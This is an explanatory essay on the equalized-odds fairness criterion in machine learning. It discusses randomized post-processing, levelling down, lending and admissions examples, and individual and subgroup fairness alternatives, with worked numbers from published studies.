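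Errors that fall on particular people are not enough to show unfairness. Kearns, Neel and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the group made up of the people it misclassified, and some qualified people will be misclassified whatever criterion the lender adopts. The neighbourhood case is troubling because the bank refuses people who would repay because of where they live. If the bank had drawn lots, the same 18 people might have lost out with less reason to complain. Equalized odds does not distinguish between the two cases, so we need a further view about which reasons for rejection are acceptable to explain why one is worse.

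### Reshuffling in trained models

Models with similar error rates can reach very different decisions about individuals. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an ordinary model on each of five data sets used in fairness research. They used several correction methods to produce fairer models with similar accuracy and fairness scores, and checked whose predictions each method had changed. On every data set, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. This was true of methods aimed at parity and of methods aimed at equalized odds.

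The result reflects more than reshuffling, because one method can close a gap by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group while another closes the same gap by rejecting more people from the advantaged group. Requiring every method to agree also makes the overlap look small. Still, the result shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy and fairness scores may be choosing between models that affect mostly different people.

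Chance alone can decide what a model predicts for a person. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a model to predict student performance, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the training process. The models mostly agreed about each student. The researchers then applied a correction that reduced the gaps in true and false positive rates and lowered accuracy only slightly. The corrected models still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

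Limiting the gap in error rates between groups can increase the number of equally accurate models, and so the disagreement among them, even though it rules some models out. In a simple case given by Long and colleagues, a single threshold makes the fewest errors, with an average gap of 0.15 across the two rates. Requiring a gap of at most 0.1 rules out that threshold and leaves two others tied for the best accuracy. Anyone whose score falls between these two thresholds gets a decision that depends on which one the developer happens to pick.

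Banks with the same error rates could disagree about every applicant. Five banks could each have a TPR of 80% in both groups but reject a different fifth of the qualified applicants, so that every qualified person was refused once. Ten banks, each with an FPR of 10%, could together lend to every unqualified applicant. Similarly, Long and colleagues prove that with enough imperfect models whose overall accuracy is equal across groups, every person can receive conflicting predictions.

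Real models may disagree much less than this. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined models for predicting reoffending that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. All the models gave the same prediction in nearly 70% of cases, and they disagreed mostly on borderline ones. They also tended to make the same mistakes. This makes the choice of model less arbitrary, but it does little to help the people the models misclassify. If five banks use models that make the same mistakes, a qualified applicant rejected by one will be rejected by the other four as well, whereas if the models were very different, another bank might accept her.

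### Insufficient or unnecessary

The reshuffling argument addresses only whether satisfying equalized odds is sufficient to make a rule fair. It starts with a rule that satisfies equalized odds and rearranges the decisions until the result looks unfair, while the criterion still holds. It can't show that equalized odds is unnecessary for fairness, because that would take a fair rule that violates the criterion, and reshuffling never produces a violation.

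According to Fleisher, developers who train a model to satisfy a criterion and then treat the model as fair assume that the criterion is sufficient for fairness, while auditors who call a system unfair because it violates a criterion assume that the criterion is necessary. The example of the bank that rejects a whole neighbourhood is therefore a problem for developers who stop once the error rates match, but it doesn't weaken ProPublica's complaint about unequal false positive rates in COMPAS. Someone could accept every example of reshuffling and still think that a fair system must have equal error rates, among other requirements.

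Hedden argues that an algorithm can be fair without having equal error rates. In his example, people receive coins labelled with their true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Hedden considers this perfectly fair, yet with one distribution of coins, the false positive rate is 30% in one room and 40% in the other, even though half the people in each room get heads.

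Hedden's example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but he says that it too is probably insufficient. Fleisher cites a case in which a bank scores applicants only by postcode in order to exclude Black borrowers. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the score is calibrated. Replacing equalized odds with calibration would therefore not answer the reshuffling argument, since calibration also constrains averages and leaves open how the bank distinguishes between individual applicants.

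## How equalized odds is enforced and who bears the errors

A bank whose model violates equalized odds can collect better data, train a new model or adjust the decisions of its existing one. Hardt and colleagues took the last approach, known as post-processing. Their method overrides some of the model's decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the applicant's group. This makes the error rates equal, but often by adding errors in the group for which the model was most accurate.

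### Which rates the bank can reach

Suppose the predictor has already recommended acceptance or rejection for every applicant. The bank can then set two probabilities for each group: a, the chance of a loan for someone the predictor accepted, and b, the chance for someone it rejected. The group's new rates are

new TPR = a × TPR + b × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = a × FPR + b × (1 − FPR).

If a is 1 and b is 0, the bank follows the predictor. If a is 0 and b is 1, it does the opposite. If both are 0, it rejects everyone, and if both are 1, it accepts everyone. On a graph of TPR against FPR, these four policies are the corners of a parallelogram. By varying a and b, the bank can reach any point inside the parallelogram and no point outside it.

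Each group has its own parallelogram, and equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point, so the bank must choose a point where the parallelograms overlap. They always share the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the bank lends by lottery. If the predictor beats chance in every group, they also share some better points.

The best shared point is the solution to a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Two groups give four unknowns, an a and a b for each. The program minimizes the expected cost of the bank's mistakes, subject to the constraints that the groups' TPRs match, their FPRs match and each probability lies between 0 and 1.

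To set up the problem, the bank only needs to know how many people in each group have each combination of outcome and prediction, so it doesn't have to open the model or look at individual records. But it must also know each new applicant's group, which *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes as a serious practical limitation. Some lenders don't have this information, and others may not use it.

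### An example in which one group loses and nobody gains

Suppose that 1,600 people from each of two groups apply for loans, that half of each group would repay, and that both kinds of mistake cost the bank the same. The predictor has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 90% in Group 0, and an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 70% in Group 1.

Group 1's parallelogram lies entirely inside Group 0's, so the bank can only choose among the points that Group 1 can reach. The best of these is Group 1's starting point. The bank therefore leaves Group 1 alone and moves Group 0 to an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 70%. Solving

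0.9a + 0.1b = 0.7 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.2

gives a = 0.7625 and b = 0.1375. In Group 0, the bank rejects a random 23.75% of the people it had approved and accepts a random 13.75% of those it had rejected. The table gives the average results.

| | Group 0 before | Group 0 after | Group 1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 720 | 560 | 560 |
| Qualified, rejected | 80 | 240 | 240 |
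| Unqualified, accepted | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 720 | 640 | 640 |
| Correct decisions | 1,440 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The adjustment changes 300 decisions in Group 0 and none in Group 1. It corrects 30 mistakes but introduces 270, so the bank makes 240 more mistakes.

The adjustment also breaks the link between an applicant's prospects of repaying and her chance of a loan.

| Group and prediction | Share who would repay | Chance of a loan afterwards |
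|---|---|---|
| Group 0, accepted by the predictor | 90% | 76.25% |
| Group 1, accepted by the predictor | 78% | 100% |
| Group 1, rejected by the predictor | 27% | 0% |
| Group 0, rejected by the predictor | 10% | 13.75% |

The applicants most likely to repay now get loans only by lottery, while some less reliable applicants from Group 1 are certain to get them. At the bottom of the table, the people least likely to repay have some chance of a loan, while people almost three times as likely to repay have none.

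The bank can't simply raise Group 1 to Group 0's level, because post-processing adds no information about who in Group 1 would repay. To bring Group 1's TPR up to 90%, the bank would have to accept a random two-thirds of the Group 1 applicants it had rejected, which would raise the group's FPR to 73%. Group 0 would then need an FPR of 73% as well.

Equal opportunity would also lower Group 0's TPR to 70% in this example, but the bank could do this by rejecting 22% of the Group 0 applicants it had approved, without lending to anyone it had rejected. It would then make about 1,298 correct decisions in Group 0, compared with 1,200 under equalized odds.

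### The objection to levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making some people worse off to achieve equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies it to fairness methods that make a predictor worse for one group without improving it for another. The worked example is a case of levelling down in this sense.

They think levelling down is rarely justified in practice. In cancer screening, for instance, missing more cancers in one group doesn't help patients in the other. They also argue that levelling down stigmatises people, damages solidarity, and wastes an opportunity to help the groups that fairness research set out to help. They trace the problem to measuring fairness only by the gap between groups, since making the better-off group worse off closes the gap as effectively as helping the worse-off group.

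As an alternative, they propose minimum rates that every group must reach but may exceed. If the bank in the example must have a TPR of at least 80% in each group, it leaves its decisions for Group 0 unchanged and accepts a random third of the people it had rejected in Group 1. Another 80 good borrowers get loans, and so do about 213 people who would default. This adds about 133 mistakes overall, compared with 240 under equalized odds, and no qualified applicant loses a loan.

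Minimum rates have drawbacks too. They raise Group 1's FPR from 20% to 47%, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm the borrower as well as the bank. They also leave a ten-point gap between the groups' TPRs, so someone who objects to unequal error rates as such would still consider the proposal unfair.

Defenders of equalized odds can reply that the extra mistakes give the bank a reason to learn more about Group 1. But the example complicates the claim that equalized odds moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the lender. Of the 240 extra mistakes, 80 are loans to people who will default, and 160 are rejections of people who would have repaid. The bank loses money on both, but the rejections also harm qualified members of Group 0.

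### Scores and the coin flip between two thresholds

A bank that has a score for each applicant, rather than just a recommendation, can do better. Each threshold on the score gives a group one FPR and one TPR. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from (0, 0), where nobody gets a loan, to (1, 1), where everybody does. The better the score predicts repayment in the group, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

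If the bank uses one threshold per group, each group is at a point on its own curve. Equal opportunity only requires the points to be at the same height, and the bank can always find thresholds that achieve this when the curves are continuous. Equalized odds requires the points to coincide, which is possible only where the curves meet. The curves may meet at a point with poor error rates, or only at their two ends. With more than two groups, the curves are unlikely to all meet anywhere except the ends.

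Hardt and colleagues' solution gives a group two thresholds. The bank accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one and flips a weighted coin for each person in between. Suppose the upper threshold alone would give an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 60%, and the lower one alone an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 90%. With a fair coin, the bank gets an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 75%. A single threshold with the same FPR might have given a TPR of 80%, so the coin flip lowers the acceptance rate of the group's qualified members by five percentage points.

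The bank can flip coins in this way to move a group to any point between its curve and the diagonal. The points every group can reach are those below all the curves, and the best of them lies on whichever curve is lowest there. The group with that curve can keep a single threshold, and only members of the better-predicted groups face the coin flip.

*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) shows that equalized odds usually requires some randomness. It proves that a rule that always treats identical applications from the same group identically can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. In one of the paper's examples, the only information about each person, apart from the group, is a yes-or-no feature. In the first group, 60% of qualified people and 40% of unqualified people have the feature. In the second, the figures are 20% and 70%. Unless a rule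 without randomness accepts or rejects a whole group, it must accept either the people with the feature or the people without it. The possible (FPR, TPR) pairs are then (40%, 60%) and (60%, 40%) in the first group and (70%, 20%) and (30%, 80%) in the second, so the groups can't match.

Tang and Zhang simulated 500 people with these characteristics. An ordinary model was 71% accurate. A non-random method designed to equalize the error rates was 55% accurate and still left a gap of 34 percentage points between the groups. A randomized method was 54% accurate and left a gap of 3 points.

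### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They divided people into four racial groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

The study assumes a lender that makes money on applicants with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a loan to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good borrower. The study compares the lender's profit under four rules with the most it could earn by setting a separate threshold for each race and ignoring fairness.

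| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs this lender almost three times as much profit as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and only equal opportunity lets the lender keep using that extra accuracy.

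Equalized odds also makes the lender more cautious. Hardt and colleagues found that non-defaulters in all four racial groups had a slightly harder time getting loans than under equal opportunity. But equalized odds removes an inequality that remains under equal opportunity, in which minority applicants who would default get loans more easily than white ones who would default.

Compared with a single threshold, equalized odds appears to do more than level down. Under a single threshold, black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian non-defaulters. Within each race, the average equalized-odds threshold lay between the profit-maximizing threshold and the parity threshold, which suggests that black applicants gained from the change. A bank that has a score can lower the threshold for a disadvantaged group as well as randomize some decisions for the other groups.

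The profit figures describe a simplified lender. A score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, meant an 18% chance of default on any account but only about a 2% chance on a new loan. The researchers used the broader measure because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly.

### What the coin flip means for applicants

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined how individuals fare when a lender applies the two-threshold method to the same credit data. In their two-group version, white applicants with rescaled scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the lower-scoring applicant was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scored 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance,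 which no white applicant had, and no black applicant had a 50% chance.

The researchers propose replacing the single coin with a chance of approval that rises smoothly with the score between the two thresholds. Accuracy and the gaps in error rates hardly changed, but the white applicant who scored 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scored 25, depending on the curve.

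This fixes the jumps and rewards higher scores, but two applicants with the same score may still have very different chances because of their race. What Small and colleagues call "equalised individual odds" requires only that any chance available to someone in one group be available to someone in every other group, possibly at a different score.

Randomness can make treatment more even. With one fixed threshold, a tiny difference in score can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that drawing the threshold at random from a continuous range can limit how sharply similar people's chances differ, in cases where no fixed rule can. Part of the problem with the two-threshold method is therefore that it gives everyone between the thresholds the same chance of acceptance.

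Tang and Zhang point out that applicants might also exploit the randomness. Someone whose score falls between the thresholds could ask the bank to run the model again until it approves her. With a 50% chance each time, she would have an 87.5% chance of approval within three attempts. If everyone did this, the bank would in effect approve everyone above the lower threshold, and it would no longer satisfy equalized odds. A bank could prevent this by drawing once for each applicant and recording the result, though rejected applicants could still ask why a coin flip should decide their loan applications.

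Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, raise a similar concern about a related method. They wanted risk estimates that were calibrated within each group and also equalized one kind of error between groups, such as the false negative rate. Their method replaces the individual estimates of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with the group's average risk. A patient with a low risk of heart disease might receive the average estimate for her age group because of a random draw.

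Pleiss and colleagues object to their own solution because it makes the predictions strictly worse for one group and treats members of that group unequally. They also prove that no other calibrated method could achieve the same equality with fewer errors unless the underlying predictions improved. A different method could still spread the harm more evenly within the group.

A lottery at least spreads the risk of rejection among everyone with the same prediction, unlike refusing a whole neighbourhood. In Group 0 of the worked example, each qualified applicant the predictor accepted has a 23.75% risk of rejection, wherever she lives. But the bank deliberately ignored evidence that the applicants who lose the lottery would repay.

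### A fixed number of places

So far the bank could lend to as many people as it liked, but a college has a fixed number of places. In *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia (2019) show that equalized odds has some strange effects under such a limit. They test it against three principles from fair division, the study of how to share limited goods.

One principle says that adding places should never reduce anyone's chances. An algorithm can satisfy both this principle and equalized odds with no further loss. A second principle applies when some people leave and the number of places falls by the share they would have received. Everyone else's chances should then stay the same. An algorithm can satisfy both this second principle and equalized odds only by giving every applicant the same chance, regardless of merit.

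The remaining principle is that nobody's chances should fall because a competitor drops out. To see how equalized odds can violate it, suppose a college has 20 places and two groups of 20 applicants. Each group has 10 strong applicants, who each have a 90% chance of graduating, and 10 weak ones, who each have a 10% chance. The college admits all 20 strong applicants, which satisfies equalized odds because both groups have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

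Now the 10 weak applicants in one group withdraw. The college can't tell the remaining members of that group apart, so future graduates and future dropouts there must have the same average chance of admission. Equalized odds then requires the same in the other group, so the college can no longer favour strong applicants over weak ones there. All 30 remaining applicants now have a two-thirds chance of admission. The withdrawals have therefore lowered the chances of the 20 strong applicants, who were previously certain of a place, even though the 10 who withdrew would not have been admitted.

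This example is extreme, because one group goes from two kinds of applicant to one. But Gölz and colleagues prove that any equalized-odds rule that avoids this paradox is, on some inputs, arbitrarily less efficient than the best equalized-odds rule. On credit data for 174,047 people, the lender had to lend almost at random to avoid the paradox.

On the same data, equalized odds alone reduced the number of loans going to people who would repay by less than 3.5%. Even a lottery would reach at least 70% of the good borrowers that the best possible rule would reach, because about 70% of the people in the data didn't default. The small reduction can be consistent with the 20% loss of profit that Hardt and colleagues found, because losing a few good borrowers can greatly reduce profit when defaults are expensive. If a lender that breaks even at an 82% repayment rate makes 1,000 loans and 950 borrowers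 repay, replacing 33 of the good borrowers with defaulters reduces the number of good borrowers by about 3.5% and the profit by about 25%.

### Whether other methods do better

Many researchers have tried to improve on post-processing by altering the training data or building the fairness constraint into training. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models on six data sets to test whether these attempts had succeeded.

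Earlier comparisons had two flaws. The methods often started from models of different accuracy, and they allowed different gaps in error rates, with post-processing usually set to allow no gap at all. To make the methods comparable, Cruz and Hardt first removed the fairness constraint from every trained model by choosing the most accurate thresholds for each group, a step they call unprocessing. They then post-processed the most accurate of the resulting models to allow gaps of various sizes. On every data set, the result matched or beat all the other models at each gap size, within statistical error.

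The other methods had some use, since a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying scores on three of the five census data sets. But once a lender had good scores, adjusting the thresholds was enough.

Tang and Zhang prove that building equalized odds into training never does worse than post-processing, and may do better. Their proof concerns a bank that adjusts only accept-or-reject predictions, which contain less information than scores. Hardt and colleagues had already shown that if a score makes the best possible use of the available information, adjusting it produces the best possible equalized-odds predictor. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern methods come close to such scores on tabular data, but they didn't test images or text.

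Researchers still use and extend post-processing. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomized post-processing to equalize error rates, then considers how to satisfy other criteria by changing the stakes of a decision. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) aims to satisfy several group criteria at once, including statistical parity and equal error rates, to within a chosen tolerance. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on synthetic data, which are artificial records designed to protect the privacy of people in the original data. In that comparison, post-processing reduced the gaps between groups more reliably than the alternatives, though some versions worked much better than others.

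### Better data first

Hardt and colleagues write that a decision maker can always invest in better features and more data, and should use their post-processing method "only when this is no longer an option". For predictions of reoffending, Pleiss and colleagues similarly consider better data or more informative features for the worse-predicted group the most meaningful improvement.

In the worked example, the bank makes 2,400 correct decisions out of 3,200 after post-processing. If it learned to predict repayment as well in Group 1 as in Group 0, it would satisfy equalized odds without coin flips and make 2,880 correct decisions. If it closed only half the gap, reaching an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 80% in Group 1, it could match those rates in Group 0 and make 2,640 correct decisions. That is the same total as before it equalized the error rates, but the TPR is ten points higher in Group 1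 and ten points lower in Group 0.

This advice addresses the complaint that equalized odds encourages banks to make their predictions worse, but it doesn't help a bank that has run out of useful data. Some groups may remain harder to predict, for instance because their members' incomes are less stable. The bank must then decide whether exactly equal error rates are worth the additional mistakes.

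The bank could also accept a small gap between the groups' error rates. Cruz and Hardt note that exact equality can force every group but one below its best achievable accuracy, and they provide software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for randomness. The same allowance would help less in the worked example, where the TPRs started 20 points apart. The bank would still reject 17.5% of the Group 0 applicants it had approved, down from 23.75%, and accept 7.5% of those it had rejected, down from 13.75%.

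## The view that fairness must protect each individual

All of these methods equalize averages, so none guarantees a particular applicant anything about her own treatment. Some researchers conclude that a fairness criterion should hold for each person or each pair of persons. Under such a criterion, a bank could not make up for refusing everyone in one neighbourhood by accepting everyone elsewhere, because a rejected applicant could compare herself with someone across the street. Deciding which comparisons count is difficult. Of the two best-known proposals, one compares people by how similar they are and the other by how qualified they are.

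### Similar chances for similar people

Dwork and colleagues require a decision maker to treat similar people similarly, a criterion usually called individual fairness. It starts with a measure of how much two people differ for the decision at hand, such as a difference in creditworthiness. The measure d(x, y) runs from 0, for people who count as identical, to 1. The decision rule M gives each person a chance of each outcome, and it must satisfy

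D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where D is the distance between the two sets of chances. For a loan, D can simply be the difference between the applicants' chances of approval. If the measure puts two applicants 0.05 apart, their chances can differ by at most five percentage points. If it puts them 1 apart, there is no restriction.

Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would usually impose the measure, or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public. The bank could then use a linear program to find the rule that best serves its own aims within the constraint.

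This criterion rules out refusing a whole neighbourhood, as long as the measure doesn't count a person's address as a difference. It also rules out reverse tokenism, since the bank can't reject one outstanding applicant while accepting others just like her. The coin flip between two thresholds also violates the criterion, because applicants' chances jump at each threshold.

But the criterion doesn't specify who should do better. Dwork and colleagues point out that two advertisers might use the same measure of creditworthiness, one to find people with good credit and the other to find people with poor credit. A bank that preferred defaulters could therefore comply, as long as an applicant's chances fell gradually as her creditworthiness rose. Holding a lottery or refusing everyone would also comply. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the criterion compares only similar people, so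 it offers little to someone very different from everybody the bank accepts.

Individual fairness doesn't imply equalized odds either. If the qualified members of one group tend to have stronger records than those of another, they can have better chances on average even though any two similar people get similar chances.

### Why similar chances require randomness

Individual fairness requires a rule that answers yes or no without randomizing to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart on its measure of similarity. An ordinary credit threshold violates this requirement because it accepts someone just above the line and refuses someone just below.

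*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proves a version of this for applicants who can raise their scores through effort. With a fixed threshold, one applicant may find it just worth the effort to reach it, while another with almost the same score does not. The two then differ sharply in both effort and outcome, and the gap exceeds what the criterion permits, however large a difference it allows per point of score.

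Drawing the threshold at random avoids the problem if the draw is not too concentrated in any part of its range. Suppose applicants' chances may differ by at most two percentage points for each point of score. The lender must then draw its threshold from a range at least 50 points wide. A linear program can find the most accurate distribution of thresholds that meets the limit, and an extra constraint can enforce statistical parity. The drawback is that the lender accepts or rejects many applicants by chance, including some whom a fixed threshold would have accepted.

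### Never favouring the less qualified

A different proposal, often called meritocratic fairness, does specify who should do better. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) requires that if one applicant's true quality is at least as high as another's, her chance of acceptance must be at least as high too. Two equally good applicants must therefore have equal chances.

When quality takes only two values, as it does in equalized odds, this means that all qualified people must have the same chance of acceptance, and all unqualified people must have the same chance as each other, which can't be higher than that of qualified people. Kearns, Neel and colleagues note that this amounts to requiring equal error rates across groups of one person each. Each person's error rate is then an average over the random choices in the decision rule, not over people.

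In the original bank example, the bank would have to give each of the 90 applicants who would repay exactly an 80% chance of a loan, and each of the 110 who would default exactly a 10% chance. It could no longer choose which qualified applicants to reject. The table applies both criteria to rules that equalized odds allows.

| Rule that equalized odds allows | Similar people get similar chances | The less qualified are never favoured |
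|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone in one neighbourhood | Ruled out if address doesn't count as a difference | Ruled out |
| Flip a coin between two thresholds | Ruled out by the jumps at the thresholds | Ruled out |
| Refuse the strongest applicants and accept the weakest | Allowed if chances change gradually | Ruled out |
| Favour people who would default | Allowed if chances change gradually | Ruled out |
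| Same lottery for everyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refuse everyone | Allowed | Allowed |

The two-valued version also rules out a policy that seems fair. A bank could not refuse the 18 applicants who would only just repay while accepting the other 72, because all 90 count as equally qualified. If quality came in degrees, the bank could give the weaker applicants a lower chance of a loan.

### When nobody knows who is qualified

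A bank can't apply this criterion directly, because it doesn't know who would repay. Suppose two applicants submit identical applications, and one would repay while the other would default. The bank can't tell them apart, so it must give them the same chance of a loan. The criterion also requires the bank to give all qualified applicants the same chance as the one who would repay, and all unqualified applicants the same chance as the one who would default. A single pair like this therefore forces the bank to give every applicant the same chance.

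Joseph and colleagues address a less difficult case, in which the decision maker learns about applicants' quality over time. They use a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result only for the option it chose, much as a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. The algorithm must avoid favouring worse applicants even while it is uncertain who is worse, so the safe course is to give two applicants equal chances until it has enough evidence to tell them apart.

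Fairness of this kind slows learning. Joseph and colleagues measure the slowdown by regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always making the best choice, and prove that fair algorithms can have much higher regret than ordinary ones. How much higher depends on how an applicant's quality relates to the information in the application. If quality is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, a fair algorithm can learn the weights with regret that grows only moderately with the number of features. For another class of relationships, the gap between fair and ordinary learning is exponential in the worst case.

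So the criterion is usable only if one assumes a lot about how qualifications show up in the data. Chouldechova and Roth consider this and the need for an agreed measure of similarity serious obstacles, and think it unclear whether individual fairness can be made practical. One could instead compare people by their estimated probability of repaying, but the criterion would then require equal treatment of people with equal risk.

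### Equal error rates in very many subgroups

Kearns, Neel and colleagues seek a compromise that still compares error rates, but across far more groups. In their example, error rates are equal across races and between sexes, yet black men and black women are treated very unequally. Checking each of the four combinations of race and sex would reveal this.

Checking combinations becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. Kearns, Neel and colleagues give the example of Facebook's hate speech policy, which protected any group defined by combining protected attributes, such as black women. Combining 18 yes-or-no attributes this way produces 2¹⁸, or 262,144, groups. The proposal therefore specifies a class of subgroups in advance and requires each subgroup's false positive rate to be close to the overall rate. The class can even be infinite, but the rules that define its subgroups must be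 fairly simple. Without that limit, an auditor could always construct a subgroup out of the people the classifier happened to misclassify.

The requirement is weaker for small subgroups. The gap between a subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate is multiplied by the share of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative true outcome, and the product must not exceed a tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01, the gap can be up to ten percentage points when subgroup members with negative outcomes make up 10% of the population, and any size when they make up 1%.

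An auditor looks only at people whose true outcome is negative and tries to predict, from their protected attributes, which of them the classifier flagged. A rule that predicts this well identifies a badly treated subgroup. Kearns, Neel and colleagues prove that auditing and prediction are equally hard. No known efficient method is guaranteed to work in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup, but the standard learning methods that work well on real prediction problems should also work for audits.

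One way to train a fair model is to set up a game between two algorithms. The Learner proposes a classifier that makes few errors, and the Auditor finds the subgroup for which it violates the fairness constraint most. The Learner then adjusts its classifier to reduce that violation, and the Auditor searches again. Over many rounds, the mixture of the Learner's classifiers approaches the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraint. The final rule picks a classifier from this mixture at random.

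The researchers tested a fast version of the game on a data set about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes. They defined a subgroup as any set of cases whose weighted sum of those attributes passed a cut-off, for any choice of weights. The method brought false positive rates close together across all these subgroups and still predicted better than a trivial rule. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study found that common fairness methods often satisfied the constraint for single attributes but substantially violated it for combinations of attributes.

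Subgroup fairness would detect a court that jailed all innocent black men. It might not detect the bank that refuses applicants from one neighbourhood, because the subgroups are defined only by protected attributes, and an address isn't usually one of them. Chouldechova and Roth ask which features should count, and give the example of clothing styles, which are innocuous alone but may matter in combination with race or gender. Adding features makes the protected subgroups smaller, but each subgroup still has members whose decisions the bank could swap without changing any error rate. Chouldechova and Roth conclude that the approach has the same weakness as other statistical criteria, though on a more limited scale.

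### Equal error rates over many decisions

*Average Individual Fairness* averages over decisions instead of people. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi observe that a person often faces many similar decisions. For example, websites repeatedly decide which advertisements to show her, and a pupil in New York applies to several schools. Each person then has her own error rate, the share of these decisions that are wrong.

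Formally, let x be a person and let f be a prediction task drawn from some distribution Q of tasks, with f(x) the true answer for that person. If h is the classifier used for the task, her error rate is

E(x) = average over tasks f of Pr(h(x) ≠ f(x)).

A system satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness if, for some rate γ, at most a fraction β of people have error rates that differ from γ by more than α. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of people must have error rates within two percentage points of γ. Another version counts only tasks for which the person's true answer is negative, which equalizes false positive rates across individuals. Counting only tasks for which the true answer is positive does the same for false negative rates, and requiring both would apply equalized odds to individuals instead of groups.

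The algorithm is again a game between an Auditor and a Learner. The Auditor gives more weight to people whose error rates are too high, and the Learner retrains its classifiers with those weights. Each person's weight is the same for every task, so the system can reuse it when a new task arrives. The researchers prove that, given enough people and tasks to learn from, the result is nearly as accurate as possible under the constraint and satisfies (6α, 2β)-average individual fairness for new people and new tasks. In the example above, this would guarantee that at least 90% of people had error rates within 12 points of the common rate.

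The researchers used the same kind of data on US communities. They treated 200 neighbourhoods as the "individuals" and 50 yes-or-no facts about them as the tasks, which they predicted from 20 other variables. As they tightened the constraint, the neighbourhoods' error rates moved closer together and the average error rate rose. Random guessing always equalizes error rates, but the algorithm achieved the same equality with considerably fewer errors than a mixture of random guesses and ordinary predictions. On 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, both the errors and the inequality were somewhat larger. The sample was too small for the theorem to provide a meaningful guarantee, so the results are encouraging evidence about the method but do not test the theorem.

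The guarantee means little to someone who faces a single decision. If a court wrongly detains a defendant at her only bail hearing, no later decisions can offset the mistake. With only one task, the criterion would require the court to give everyone the same chance of an error, which brings back the problem that the court doesn't know who is innocent.

Averaging also assumes that the decisions matter about equally. Two people who each suffer 5 errors in 50 decisions have the same error rate, even if one saw five irrelevant advertisements and the other lost a mortgage. The criterion therefore fits advertising better than it fits lending or bail.

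### Who decides which people are similar

Individual fairness in its original form needs the measure of similarity, though it doesn't need many decisions per person. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, and that in practice it would be society's best current approximation. Chouldechova and Roth object that defining the measure would itself require solving a difficult problem about fairness. For example, people who disagree about whether a gap in employment should count against a borrower will also disagree about which applicants are similar.

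Dwork and colleagues reply that institutions already use such measures. Lenders treat people with the same credit score as alike, and colleges' admissions procedures rely on a view about which applicants are comparable. Under their proposal, these measures would be public, so people could criticize and improve them. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a measure, but it doesn't settle which one a regulator should choose when people disagree.

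Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, try to do without a general measure. They show judges pairs of individuals and offer four answers: the two should be treated the same, A should do at least as well as B, B should do at least as well as A, or there is no constraint. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that respects the answers, within a chosen tolerance. If a judge says Alice should do at least as well as Bob, and the model gives Alice a 50% chance of a loan and Bob an 80% chance, the gap is 30 points, so a tolerance of 10 points leaves a violation of 20. The judges don't have to explain their answers or agree with one another.

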